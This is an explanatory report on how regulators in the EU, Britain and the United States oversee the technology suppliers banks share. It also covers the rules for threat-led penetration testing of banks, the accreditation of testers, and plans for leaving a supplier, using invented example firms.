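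The threat to make banks stop using a provider is least believable against the providers for whom the law exists. Brackwater qualified because 420 banks would find it highly difficult to move. If supervisors ordered all of them to stop using its ledger, they would cause the outage they were trying to prevent, and Brackwater's managers know this. Supervisors can instead suspend only the deployment of a service. Forbidding banks to put new work on Brackwater's systems would cost it future sales without shutting down any ledger. Against the hardest-to-replace providers, supervisors would probably dare to use only measures like this and bad publicity.

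### Whether supervision reduces concentration

DORA sets no limit on how many banks may use the same provider, and the overseers cannot break up a provider or move its customers to other providers. The law mainly aims to make failures rarer and less harmful, but any that still occur would hit many banks at once. The authorities warned in their annual report for 2025 that heavy reliance on a few technology providers, often from outside the Union, raised the risk of failures that spread through the whole system.

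It would be hard to go further and limit concentration directly. A cap on market share could force banks to leave a well-run provider for a worse one, and the move itself can cause outages. Some concentration is unavoidable when few companies can provide a service well. DORA's registers help supervisors see where the concentration lies. Before the registers, supervisors could find out about a shared dependency by asking firms one at a time or waiting for it to fail.

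## How Britain and the United States supervise banks' shared suppliers

On 13 July 2021 the Bank of England warned that British banks were coming to rely on very few cloud companies. On 13 July 2026 British regulators began to oversee the first four of them directly: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. All four were already on the European Union's list. The United States has no comparable list, but a 1962 law lets its bank examiners visit almost any company, however small, that does a bank's routine work.

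### From a warning to a law

The warning came from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. The committee had been monitoring banks' reliance on outside suppliers since 2017, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024). During the pandemic, banks sped up their plans to move work to the cloud. The committee said in the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021) that this could increase the risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers directly.

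Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also complained that big cloud companies could dictate terms even to important financial firms. He said some used this power to withhold information that customers needed to monitor their risks (Jones and Milliken, 2021).

In the Bank of England's *Appendix 6* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis of new rules, regulators pointed out that checks by individual banks could not deal with the whole sector's reliance on shared suppliers. Firms had also told them that it was hard to discuss resilience meaningfully with some suppliers.

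In 2022 the British government announced a plan to supervise banks' shared suppliers, and Parliament passed the Financial Services and Markets Act in 2023. The Act lets the Treasury, the finance ministry, designate suppliers as "critical third parties". Three regulators then oversee these suppliers jointly: the Bank itself, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers and markets.

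The regulators consulted on their rules from December 2023 and received 62 responses. Banks and suppliers often disagreed, according to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024). Suppliers wanted the regulators to rely on existing certificates and tests, while banks wanted more information from suppliers and more accountability. The final rules came out in November 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2025, but did not yet apply to anyone because the Treasury had not designated any suppliers.

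### A test without percentages

The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the British financial system or confidence in it. It has to consider how important the services are to essential activities, and how many firms and what types of firms use them.

The law sets no numerical thresholds, so a British version of Brackwater, the invented software company, could not escape designation by narrowly missing one. The Treasury could still decide that its failure would threaten the system. But the company would find it harder to predict the Treasury's decision or show that it was mistaken.

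The three regulators usually recommend candidates. They first look at concentration, including whether a supplier's customers are important to the financial system, and then at how a disruption could spread from those customers to others. They also ask whether competitors have enough capacity to take over and how hard it would be for customers to switch, according to the Bank of England's *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024). They consider, too, whether the supplier has access to its customers' data or other assets. If it does, a break-in at the supplier might harm many banks even if its service never stopped.

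British law covers more kinds of supplier than EU law, which covers only technology suppliers. In principle, the Treasury could designate a company that delivers banknotes. But the regulators do not usually recommend designating suppliers that they or another authority already supervise for the resilience of the same service. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number, so a supplier that matters a great deal to forty small lenders, but not to the financial system as a whole, will probably not be designated.

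### Eighteen months without a designation

On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted more than 1,000 companies around the world. They included Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, according to *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025). British rules for such suppliers had been in force since January, but regulators could not apply them to Amazon because the Treasury had not designated the company. Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the responsible minister to ask why it had not, Computer Weekly (2025) reported.

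Ministers and officials appeared before the committee two weeks later. James Fairburn, a Treasury official, said a decision would probably take about six months once the regulators had supplied a list of candidates, according to Financial Institutions News. Committee members asked why the process was so slow when several suppliers had already said they expected to be designated. Global Relay's *Major cloud services providers to come under remit of UK regulators* reports that ministers said direct supervision should be possible in about a year.

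In January 2026 the committee published a report on AI in financial services. It noted that the regime was more than a year old and that no company had yet been designated under it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026). The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Treasury replied in April that it was still gathering evidence, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury announced the four designations on 10 July, but it has yet to designate a company that specialises in AI.

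The formal procedure explains part of the delay. The Treasury has to consult the regulators and the supplier, which usually gets three months to respond. The Treasury then takes up to three more months to decide. It also has to choose which legal entity to designate, because a global cloud company has many. It chose Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. Parliament does not vote on designations, so the consultation is the supplier's main chance to object.

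But those steps should take about six months, and the Treasury took eighteen. Fairburn's answer suggests that the regulators had not sent their list by November 2025, ten months after the rules took effect. The regulators may have wanted better data. EU supervisors can consult registers of banks' technology contracts, whereas British regulators have relied on occasional requests for information and other supervisory records. Firms will not have to submit regular registers of their important suppliers until 18 March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

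Better data would help with borderline cases, but no one needed a register to know that British banks used Amazon and Microsoft. The committee at the Bank had singled out cloud companies in 2021, and the Treasury later described the four as the largest cloud suppliers to British finance. The Treasury could have designated them without a recommendation, so the MPs had a good case. An earlier designation might not have prevented the October outage, which began in the United States, but Amazon would have had to explain it to the British regulators and the affected banks.

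### What the four companies must do

PRA (2024) sets out the duties, and the other two regulators have issued rules with the same effect. Six fundamental rules require a provider to act with integrity, to act with due skill, care and diligence, to act prudently, to manage its risks effectively, to organise its affairs responsibly, and to be open and cooperative with the regulators. The last rule covers everything the provider sells to financial firms. The other five apply only to "systemic" services, meaning those whose failure could threaten the financial system or confidence in it.

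Eight operational requirements are more specific:

- **Governance:** appoint a contact person for the regulators and make clear which staff are responsible for what.
- **Risk management:** identify risks to the service and learn from earlier incidents.
- **Supply chain:** take reasonable steps to ensure that essential subcontractors cooperate and give the regulators relevant information.
- **Technology and cyber resilience:** protect the systems behind the service and test the protections regularly.
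- **Change management:** assess, test and approve every change before introducing it.
- **Mapping:** record which people, technology and subcontractors each service needs, and how they depend on one another.
- **Incident management:** set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service and keep a "playbook" for dealing with incidents.
- **Termination:** prepare to end a service in an orderly way, help transfer it and return customers' data.

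The provider also has to test itself against "severe but plausible" disruptions. For example, a cloud company might check whether its services to banks would stay within the limits it has set if a flood and a power failure closed two of its data centres for three days.

Those limits may not suit its customers. The draft guidance expected a provider to consider how much disruption its client firms could tolerate and to match their limits as far as possible, but the regulators dropped this after the consultation. A bank that can survive without its payment system for only two hours may therefore depend on a provider whose limit is six. The provider must tell the bank what that limit is, so the bank can at least arrange a backup.

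| When | What the provider owes |
|---|---|
| Within three months of designation (by mid-October 2026 for the first four) | An interim self-assessment for the regulators |
| Within twelve months (by mid-July 2027) | The first map of each systemic service, an incident playbook, and a rehearsal of it with a representative sample of client firms |
| Every year after the interim version | A full self-assessment, which clients also receive, with redactions where appropriate |
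| At least every two years after the first rehearsal | Another rehearsal, with a report to the regulators |

The provider must report an incident to the regulators and the affected firms "as soon as is practicable", with no fixed number of hours, if it seriously disrupts a systemic service or may seriously harm client firms' data or other assets. The first report describes the disruption, its cause if known, and how long recovery should take. The provider sends an update whenever the situation changes significantly. After fixing the problem, it must send a final report on the root causes and how likely the incident is to happen again.

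Only the regulators receive the names of all the affected firms. They can see at once that six large banks, for example, have lost the same service, while each bank learns only about the failure and its own part in it. This protects commercial secrets, but a bank may not know whether the rival it had hoped to route payments through is also affected.

A provider must also notify the regulators immediately if a lawsuit, a criminal case or a shortage of money could seriously affect its ability to deliver a systemic service, even if nothing has been disrupted yet.

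### Banks still answer for their suppliers

A bank remains responsible for choosing its suppliers, monitoring them and planning for their failure, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). If a bank runs its payments on Amazon's cloud and Amazon has an outage, the bank must still answer to its supervisor, even though the Bank of England oversees Amazon. The FCA has also warned that using a designated provider would not protect a bank from enforcement action.

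This is sensible, because the regulators look at the provider's service and only the bank knows how it uses that service. A cloud company might be able to keep copies of data in two regions and pass every test, but a bank that has paid to use only one region could still lose its data in a fire. The regulators acknowledge that cloud companies and their customers share responsibility for security and resilience, but say this model has limits for managing risks to the whole system.

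In twelve of the 62 responses to the consultation, respondents worried that designation would act as a quality mark, as critics of the EU regime also fear. British rules explicitly forbid a provider from suggesting that the regulators have approved or endorsed it, or that customers gain an advantage by choosing a designated company. In a letter quoted by HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a provider's services.

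The rule should prevent misleading advertisements, but it cannot stop banks from treating the public list as a recommendation. The regulators think further concentration is unlikely, partly because the costs of compliance and the risk of enforcement might put customers off. I find the point about costs unconvincing for companies as large as these four, since the regulators describe the costs as small compared with what such companies already spend.

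### Orders, but no fines

British regulators can give a designated provider binding orders, which EU regulators cannot do. If they thought a cloud company was introducing software updates carelessly, they could order it to stop. They can also demand information, investigate, and require a review by an outside expert at the provider's expense. Similar reviews of financial firms' technology have cost about £1.1 million on average. The expert's contract must allow the expert to tell the regulators about serious problems, even if the provider wants them kept confidential.

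The regulators can publicly criticise a provider that breaks the rules, put conditions on its services, or ban it from serving financial firms. Parliament did not give them the power to fine it, whereas the EU's overseers can impose daily penalties on a provider that withholds information. Five responses to the FCA's consultation warned that a ban could hurt banks and their customers, and the FCA agreed that banks might struggle to find an alternative. The EU's last resort of making banks leave a provider has the same weakness. The regulators' most useful power is probably ordering a provider to fix a specific problem.

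Compliance should be cheap for companies of this size. In 2023 the regulators estimated that each provider would spend between £660,000 and £930,000 at the start and about £500,000 a year after that, or roughly £2 million a year for four providers. The estimate is rough, partly because only 12 suppliers gave usable answers to the regulators' survey. The regulators also used figures from large financial firms that had followed similar rules.

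The benefits are much harder to estimate. The regulators could find no supplier failure that had endangered the whole system, so they took the average cost of three serious incidents at individual banks, about £189 million, and multiplied it by five because up to five firms used the same supplier for the same kind of important service. This gave an estimated cost of £947 million for a major failure at a shared supplier. They concluded that the regime would bring a net benefit of £5 million to £62 million a year.

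Those figures assumed 20 designated providers, which would together spend about £10 million a year. The regulators expected to spend no more than another £10 million. If their figure is also annual, the regime would cover its running costs by preventing one £947 million failure about every 47 years. It seems plausible that the regime could do this, but nobody has the evidence to show it. None of the three incidents started at an outside supplier, and multiplying by five leaves out any market panic.

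### Two overseers for the same companies

British and EU supervisors now both oversee the four companies. The supervisors signed an agreement on 14 January 2026 to coordinate their oversight and share information. Britain had not designated any suppliers by then, but a person familiar with the Bank of England's thinking said the agreement could take effect anyway, according to *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Muvija M and Young, 2026).

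The agreement should spare providers some duplicated work, and it gives EU inspectors a way to tell British regulators about weaknesses they find in data centres. British regulators will probably need this help because three of the four designated entities are registered in Ireland or Luxembourg. Unlike the EU, Britain does not require a provider to have a local subsidiary, only a British address for receiving official documents.

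In HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, Microsoft promised to comply fully, and Google said the framework could increase trust if the regulators implemented it well. Many of the British requirements resemble the EU's, so the companies had already done some of the work needed to comply.

### American examiners and a law from 1962

In 1962, few small American banks could afford their own computer. The Bank Service Company Act of that year let several banks jointly own a company that sorted cheques, calculated interest and kept accounts for them. It also let federal regulators examine this work, so that a bank could not escape supervision by moving its bookkeeping to another company.

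The power extends to independent companies that do such work under contract. Regulators may examine the service as if the bank were providing it on its own premises, as Shared Assessments (2024), a membership organisation for supplier-risk specialists, told British regulators in a consultation. A bank must notify its regulator of a new arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or the service starting, whichever comes first. No minister has to designate the supplier, and the supplier does not have to be important to the whole financial system.

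In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency share supervision of banks' technology suppliers. Their 2012 handbook on examining these suppliers describes a joint programme for the largest. A supplier is a candidate if it runs essential systems for many banks under more than one regulator, or if it works from data centres in several regions. The agencies' regional offices choose which smaller suppliers to examine according to risk.

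Suppose a company with 30 employees keeps the ledgers of 60 community banks in Iowa and Nebraska. If it failed, people in dozens of small towns might be unable to withdraw their money, but the effect on Wall Street would be small. The company would almost certainly be too small to designate under the British test. American examiners could still visit it, because they could examine the same ledgers if the banks kept them themselves.

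Examiners assess a supplier's auditing, its management, how it develops and buys systems, and how reliably it delivers its services, and then give it an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. They use poor ratings to decide where to look more closely. A poor rating can also lead client banks to put pressure on the supplier, since the agencies share the main part of the report with them.

The reports are otherwise confidential, so neither the public nor a bank still deciding whether to sign a contract can read them. A bank therefore cannot see the examiners' findings when it is most free to choose another supplier, and by the time it can, it may already be tied to the supplier for years.

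### Four hours and thirty-six hours

The three agencies adopted a rule on computer incidents in November 2021 that gives banks and their suppliers separate duties. Both had to comply from 1 May 2022.

A supplier must warn each affected client bank as soon as possible after determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services to that bank for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. Such incidents include any event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its data, even if it is not an attack. The supplier must notify at least one contact chosen by the bank. Planned maintenance is exempt if the supplier has told the bank about it in advance.

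The bank must tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that a "notification incident" has occurred. This is a computer-security incident that has materially disrupted or degraded any of the following, or is reasonably likely to: the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers, a business line whose failure would cost it a material amount of revenue, profit or value, or operations whose failure would threaten the country's financial stability.

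Suppose a supplier's system fails at 9 a.m. on a Monday. By 11 a.m. its engineers conclude that repairs will take all day, and they warn 60 client banks. One bank determines at 3 p.m. that this is a notification incident, so it must tell its regulator by 3 a.m. on Wednesday. Another has a working backup and may not need to report anything.

The 36 hours start when the bank determines that it has a reportable incident, so a bank that takes a day to understand a failure has a day longer to report it. The rule also does not require the supplier to notify the regulators, who have to work out from the banks' separate reports that several of them have the same problem. By contrast, a British provider would send the regulators one report naming all the affected firms.

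### A request to designate the cloud

In the summer of 2019, the bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had taken data on about 100 million people in the United States from its systems on Amazon's cloud. That August, two members of Congress, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council to consider designating the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "financial market utilities" whose failure would threaten the financial system. The council, a group of senior regulators led by the Treasury secretary, has the power to make such designations.

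The council did not designate the cloud providers as financial market utilities in response. The category fits them awkwardly because Congress defined such a utility as an operator of a system through which financial institutions transfer, clear or settle payments or other transactions. Amazon rents computers to such systems but does not obviously operate one.

In February 2023, the US Treasury published a report on banks' use of the cloud. It raised problems similar to those Bailey described in 2021, including the small number of suppliers and the limited information they gave banks. The Treasury followed the report with a steering group to improve cooperation between regulators, but not with a new power to designate suppliers.

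### Few large suppliers or many small ones

The American system is clearly faster. Examiners can visit a new supplier as soon as a bank starts to use it, while the Treasury in London needs about six months to designate each supplier, even after receiving a recommendation. If a small company became important to banks within a year, British regulators might still be asking it for evidence when it had its first big failure. They try to spot such companies early, and the new registers should help from 2027.

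US powers also cover more small suppliers. These are more likely to be badly run without anyone noticing, and their customers are often small banks that lack the staff to check them properly. But wide powers do not guarantee frequent visits, because examiners responsible for hundreds of suppliers have less time for each one. A single visit to a global cloud company may also reveal little about how it works.

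Britain's approach suits very large suppliers better. The four companies have continuing duties between inspections and must rehearse incidents with their customers. The estimated cost of £500,000 a year is trivial for Microsoft, but a 30-person company could pay several engineers with that money and might stop serving banks instead. Several respondents to the British consultation warned that suppliers could leave the market, though the regulators thought the risk very small for the kind of company they expected to designate.

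Each country also gives client banks information that the other does not. British banks get test results, tolerance limits and a yearly self-assessment, all written by the supplier. American banks can read independent examiners' findings, which are better evidence but may be out of date by the time a bank needs them. A bank that had both could check the supplier's account of itself against the examiners' findings.

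## Controlled attacks on banks and the rules for those who run them

A threat-led penetration test is a controlled attack on a bank's live systems that copies the methods of real attackers. The bank's security staff do not know it is a test. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in one system at a time, while a threat-led test imitates a whole attack, which might start with a phone call to the helpdesk and end in the payment system.

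Britain has tested banks with controlled attacks since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, and DORA requires such tests of the most important financial firms in the European Union. The specialist companies that carry out the attacks are more like AI evaluators than any other suppliers that banks share, because they sell a judgement about somebody else's system. Regulators control who may do the work, and in Britain they now press banks not to keep hiring the same company.

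### From the regulators' letter to the last repair

A British bank's controlled attack test begins with a letter from the regulators. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*, the bank then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask for a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a bank can also request one.

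Tarnside appoints a control group, a few senior people who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. The regulators must approve any change to the group, and they choose which of the bank's services to test, such as card payments. The control group proposes the systems behind those services, then agrees with the regulators on what the attackers should try to do, such as read customers' data or alter a payment.

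The bank then hires a threat intelligence provider to work out who might attack it and how, and a penetration tester to carry out the attack. The intelligence work takes about ten weeks. The researchers look for anything a criminal could use, such as a leaked password or an exposed server. Real attackers may spend months on this, so Tarnside saves the researchers time by telling them about its systems and past incidents.

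If the researchers find a serious vulnerability, they must tell the control group immediately, and the bank may close it. The testers can then simulate the vulnerability during the attack, so they do not lose a way in because it was reported. At a three-hour workshop, the regulators comment on the proposed scenarios and see the draft attack plan.

The attack phase lasts about 14 weeks. The testers try to capture agreed "flags", such as control of a payment system. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up". For example, if nobody at Tarnside opens the testers' malicious emails, the group might give them an ordinary employee's account so they can still test the defences inside the network. The regulators must agree to any leg-up, and the testers must record it in their report.

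The testers usually deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They also interview the security staff, assess how well the staff detected and responded to the attack, and give an opinion on what else they could have achieved with more time. The test has no pass or fail grade. Tarnside writes a repair plan, and the regulators follow its progress for six to twelve months or longer.

### A tester that the bank chooses

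Tarnside selects the testers, so it could pick a lenient company or push for a favourable report. To counter this, the regulators require the bank to give them any draft they request as well as the final version, so they can notice if a criticism disappears. Testers must also tell the regulators if they suspect that the bank has left a weak system out of the test, warned its security staff or put pressure on the testers. A bank that suspects its testers of manipulating the test must report them to CREST, their professional body.

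A company that hopes to be hired again still has a reason not to report its client. Having regulators at the workshops probably helps more, because the bank and the testers have to explain the results in front of them.

The regulators do not need every technical detail. Before sharing a report with them, the bank removes personal information, system names, network addresses and configuration details. This makes the regulators' files less useful to a thief, who might otherwise find in them instructions for breaking into several large banks.

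### How testers avoid breaking the bank

Both the British and EU schemes test a bank's live systems because a copy, though safer to test, might lack the forgotten server or careless employee that a real attacker would exploit. CBEST, the British scheme, makes exceptions for legal or ethical reasons.

The control group assesses the risks beforehand and can halt the test at any time. The testers also need permission covering the systems involved before they attack, since they could otherwise break the Computer Misuse Act. If a scenario calls for destroying data, they may stop once they have the access to do it. A test may also exclude some attacks, such as flooding a website with traffic.

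The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers the clean-up in more detail. After a test, testers must remove any malicious software and back doors, securely delete stolen passwords, and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. They also need "kill switches" that limit their tools to the agreed systems and dates, and they may not deliberately interrupt a critical function or attack systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation.

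The rules also treat the defenders as a source of risk. A security team that detects an intruder may shut down a payment system to keep them out, and customers would suffer the same outage as in a real attack. The control team must therefore be told when staff detect the test, and must stop the response from escalating if necessary.

### The European timetable

The EU rules follow an older European framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). DORA made this kind of testing a legal duty for selected firms, which must run a test at least every three years unless supervisors change the frequency. Supervisors normally select systemically important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories, as well as payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. They can excuse a firm if its risks do not justify a test.

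| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The firm submits a project plan and names the head of its control team | 3 months from the authority's notice |
| The firm submits the scope, approved by its management body | 6 months from the notice |
| Researchers gather threat intelligence | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Testers attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers report to the control team | 4 weeks after the attack ends |
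| Defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack | 10 weeks after the attack ends |
| The firm submits a summary and a repair plan | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete |

Each test uses at least three scenarios, one of which may be based on an imagined future threat. Replaying the attack afterwards is valuable because the testers and defenders saw different things. If the testers copied customer files on the fortieth day and the defenders' logs show nothing, the bank has found a gap in its monitoring that neither side's report would have explained as well alone.

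After the test, the authority gives the firm an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other countries can recognise the test. A firm with badly defended systems can still get an attestation, because it covers how the firm ran the test.

The European Commission also encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same firm during the test. This is meant to protect confidentiality and encourage learning, and a bank may well be franker with someone who is not also its supervisor.

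### One attack for many banks

A bank that tests its own payment system may also have to test a supplier's systems. DORA therefore requires suppliers of critical or important functions to agree by contract to take part in their clients' tests. These tests differ from the scenario tests that designated suppliers in Britain run on themselves.

If 30 of the banks that use Brackwater, the invented ledger company, each ran a test every three years and every test included the ledger, Brackwater would face ten attacks a year. If each attack lasted 12 weeks, an average of more than two teams would be attacking it at any time, and its engineers could easily mistake a real intruder for a tester.

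Article 26 allows several banks to share one test of a supplier, called a pooled test. The supplier hires an outside tester directly, and one of the banks directs the work. At least one scenario must include the supplier's own systems. Each bank still assesses its own risks. The test then counts as a threat-led test for every bank that takes part.

The European Union's rules allow pooling only if an ordinary test could reasonably be expected to harm the supplier's services to customers outside DORA, or the confidentiality of those customers' data. A cloud company that also serves hospitals could qualify, but Brackwater could not if all its customers were financial firms covered by DORA, however many controlled attacks it faced.

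Pooling also concentrates risk, because if the one team overlooks a flaw in the supplier, all 30 banks get credit for a test that missed it. The supplier can also hire the team that tests it. Direction by a client bank and approval by the authorities reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it.

I still think a pooled test of a large cloud supplier is better than many cautious separate ones. The testers can spend longer on the supplier's systems, and the supplier has more reason to cooperate if it has to prepare for only one attack.

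### Who may attack a bank

In Britain, both the intelligence provider and the penetration tester must hold CBEST accreditation. They must belong to CREST, follow its enforceable codes of conduct and employ people it has certified. CREST certifies managers of threat intelligence, managers of simulated attacks, and the specialists who carry out those attacks. Certified staff sign off all the major work. A bank must tell the regulators if it suspects a tester is using underqualified people.

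The EU has no single list of approved testing companies. Testers must either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They also need an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of a test, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The bank checks the team it wants to hire and sends the evidence to the authority, which can block the contract.

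| EU minimum for outside providers | Threat intelligence | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Team | A manager and one other person | A manager and two testers |
| Experience | 5 years for the manager, 2 for the other person | 5 years for the manager, 2 for each tester |
| References from earlier assignments | 3 | 5 |
| Earlier assignments, counted across the team | 3 | 5 |

One company may supply both the researchers who write the attack scenarios and the attackers who carry them out, but it must keep the two teams separate. Otherwise, the attackers might write scenarios around the tricks they know best, and researchers who reported to the attackers could come under pressure to help them. Neither team may come from a provider that is defending the bank at the time.

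The threat intelligence provider must always come from outside the bank. A bank can use its own staff for the attack if the authority approves, but they must have worked for the bank or its group's technology provider for at least a year. A bank that does this must use outside testers for every third test. A mixed team counts as internal, so a bank cannot meet this requirement by adding one consultant to a team of employees.

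A firm tested once every three years could therefore go nine years between attacks by outsiders. That is a long time in computer security, and in-house testers may be friends with the people who built the defences. The largest banks, those that EU law classes as "significant" for banking supervision, must use outside testers every time.

### Signs of a small market

The Bank of England's guide refers banks to CREST's register of approved companies but doesn't state how many there are. The suggested lengths of the four phases add up to about 34 weeks, whereas the average project takes nine to twelve months. The guide lists the availability of providers, the bank's purchasing process and the nature of its repair plan among the reasons timetables vary. Testers may therefore sometimes be hard to book, but the bank's own legal and purchasing work could also cause the delay.

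In exceptional circumstances, EU rules let a bank that cannot find a suitable provider hire one that falls short of some requirements, such as the number of references. The bank must reduce the resulting risks and record how it does so. The authority can refuse if it does not think the circumstances are exceptional. This provision shows that regulators thought shortages were possible, but not that any have occurred.

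The evidence of concern about repeated hiring is stronger. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), regulators "strongly encourage" banks to change providers after each test, to reduce "concentration risk on a single provider" and expose banks to different methods. Banks that do not change can expect closer scrutiny and questions about why. Articles 26 and 27 of DORA contain no similar rule, so a European bank could hire the same outside company every time.

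Rotation also gives a tester less reason to please the bank, because the tester does not expect to return for the next test. But a new team must spend time learning systems that the old one already understood.

Rotation also does little about concentration across the whole sector. If two companies each tested half of Britain's banks and swapped clients after each round, every bank would change testers every time, but a weakness in one company's methods would still affect half the banks in each round and all of them over two rounds. To detect this concentration, regulators would need to count how many banks each company tests, as well as check whether each bank has changed companies.

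### What the attackers found in 2025

The latest British findings come from 13 tests, in which regulators counted 469 successful "tactics", or about 36 per test. A tactic is one step in an attack, such as gaining wider access or hiding from a monitoring system, so 469 is not the number of times testers broke into banks. A success rate can't be calculated without the number of failed attempts.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Testers exploited unpatched computers, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had left in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Once inside, testers benefited from accounts with too much access and networks with too few internal barriers. Poorly tuned monitoring made it harder for some firms to detect an attack early.

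The Bank of England reports that the most common test scenarios involved compromised suppliers, attempts to trick staff, and malicious employees. The tests therefore already cover one of the dangers of shared suppliers, although from a single bank's point of view.

The banks scored themselves above their targets for gathering and using information about threats in all four areas, from governance to daily operations. This does not contradict the attack results, since a bank can know a great deal about criminals and still leave passwords in a spreadsheet. But it is a good reason to test defences as well as ask banks about them.

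Similar problems recur from year to year. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, and notes that these gaps exist even at some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions. But the tests cover different banks in different years, so a recurring problem does not prove that any particular bank failed to fix what its test found.

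### Learning from secret reports

If Tarnside's testers find a way into its payment system, other banks could benefit from knowing, but so could criminals. Regulators therefore read the reports from all the banks they have tested and publish common weaknesses without naming anyone. They also ask the testers what went well and badly, and use the answers to improve the scheme.

Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) notes that these lessons used to reach only the firms that took part. Regulators shared them with the whole financial sector in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) and encouraged firms to look for similar weaknesses and brief their senior executives and internal auditors. Publication had become annual by the time of the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024), which marked the scheme's tenth anniversary.

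Anonymity makes the advice general. A small bank can learn that other banks have trouble with passwords, which it probably knew already, but not that a particular product has a dangerous default setting. The regulators may also struggle to spot a fault that several banks share, because banks remove system names and configuration details from the reports. The regulators can request supporting information, but they first need a reason to suspect a shared fault.

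In its latest findings, the Bank of England described for the first time the techniques that testers commonly used, in the terms of a standard catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. A bank's security staff can look up a technique there and check whether they would detect it, without learning which bank failed to detect it. Britain also introduced a related scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring threat-led tests to a wider range of firms.

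### Whether accreditation is worth the cost

The best argument for accreditation is safety. An incompetent tester could stop a bank's payments or leave a back door open, and a bank that hires testers only every few years may not be good at judging them. Central accreditation also saves work. Twenty European banks that hire the same team must each check its qualifications and send evidence to an authority, whereas British banks can start from one register of accredited testers.

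It is harder to show that accredited testers find more than unaccredited ones. Accredited testers often succeeded in 2025, but unaccredited testers might also have found weaknesses such as passwords stored in a shared folder. A fair comparison would require both kinds of tester to attack the same systems, and few banks would allow that on their live payment systems.

The main argument against accreditation is that it can drive out competitors. The scheme's 13 tests a year each provide work for one attack team. If ten companies were accredited, a number I chose for illustration, each would average 1.3 of these jobs a year but have to employ certified staff all year round. They can spread the cost by selling the same skills to other clients, but a small company might reasonably decide not to seek accreditation. Tighter entry rules contributed to a shortage of medical device certifiers in Europe.

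The EU requires references from penetration testing and red-teaming, but not necessarily at banks. A newcomer can earn them by testing retailers or power companies, so the requirement is less of a barrier than it looks. A young company would probably find it harder to recruit a manager with five years' experience.

I think accrediting testers is justified for attacks on live banks, because a careless tester can immediately harm people who never agreed to the test. But British regulators could show the drawbacks of accreditation more clearly by publishing how many companies carried out the 13 tests, how many banks used the same company as before, and how long banks waited for a team. They could do this without identifying any bank.

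## Plans for leaving a supplier and what outages showed

A bank can test a supplier thoroughly and still have to leave it if the supplier gets worse, changes owner or goes bankrupt. An exit plan is a plan for doing this while keeping the service running. British and EU regulators want banks to have one for each important outside service. But the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 and the Amazon outage of 2025 both required repairs within hours, while carrying out an exit plan usually takes months.

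### What goes into a plan

Suppose an invented bank, Tarnside, keeps its ledger on software from an equally fictional supplier, Brackwater. Tarnside's plan for leaving Brackwater begins with triggers, the events that would make it consider leaving. It might choose three outages of more than an hour in one quarter, so that its managers don't have to debate whether the service is bad enough. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, suggests other triggers in its July 2025 guide to cloud outsourcing, including a merger or sale of the supplier, a data centre's move to another country, and a significant change in a subcontractor's cybersecurity risk (ECB, 2025). Tarnside can act on these triggers only if its contract lets it leave on those grounds.

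The plan also has to cover who will run the ledger next, which could be another supplier or Tarnside itself. The ECB recommends keeping a list of qualified alternatives and reviewing it regularly, since a company that was suitable three years ago may have stopped selling to banks. Running the ledger in-house requires staff who know how, and a bank that outsourced the work ten years ago may no longer employ any.

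Then Tarnside has to get its data back. If it has 400 terabytes and a one-gigabit-per-second connection, copying alone takes about 37 days, and the new software may store accounts in a different format. The ECB therefore wants banks to check how much data they have and how they would move it before estimating how long an exit would take.

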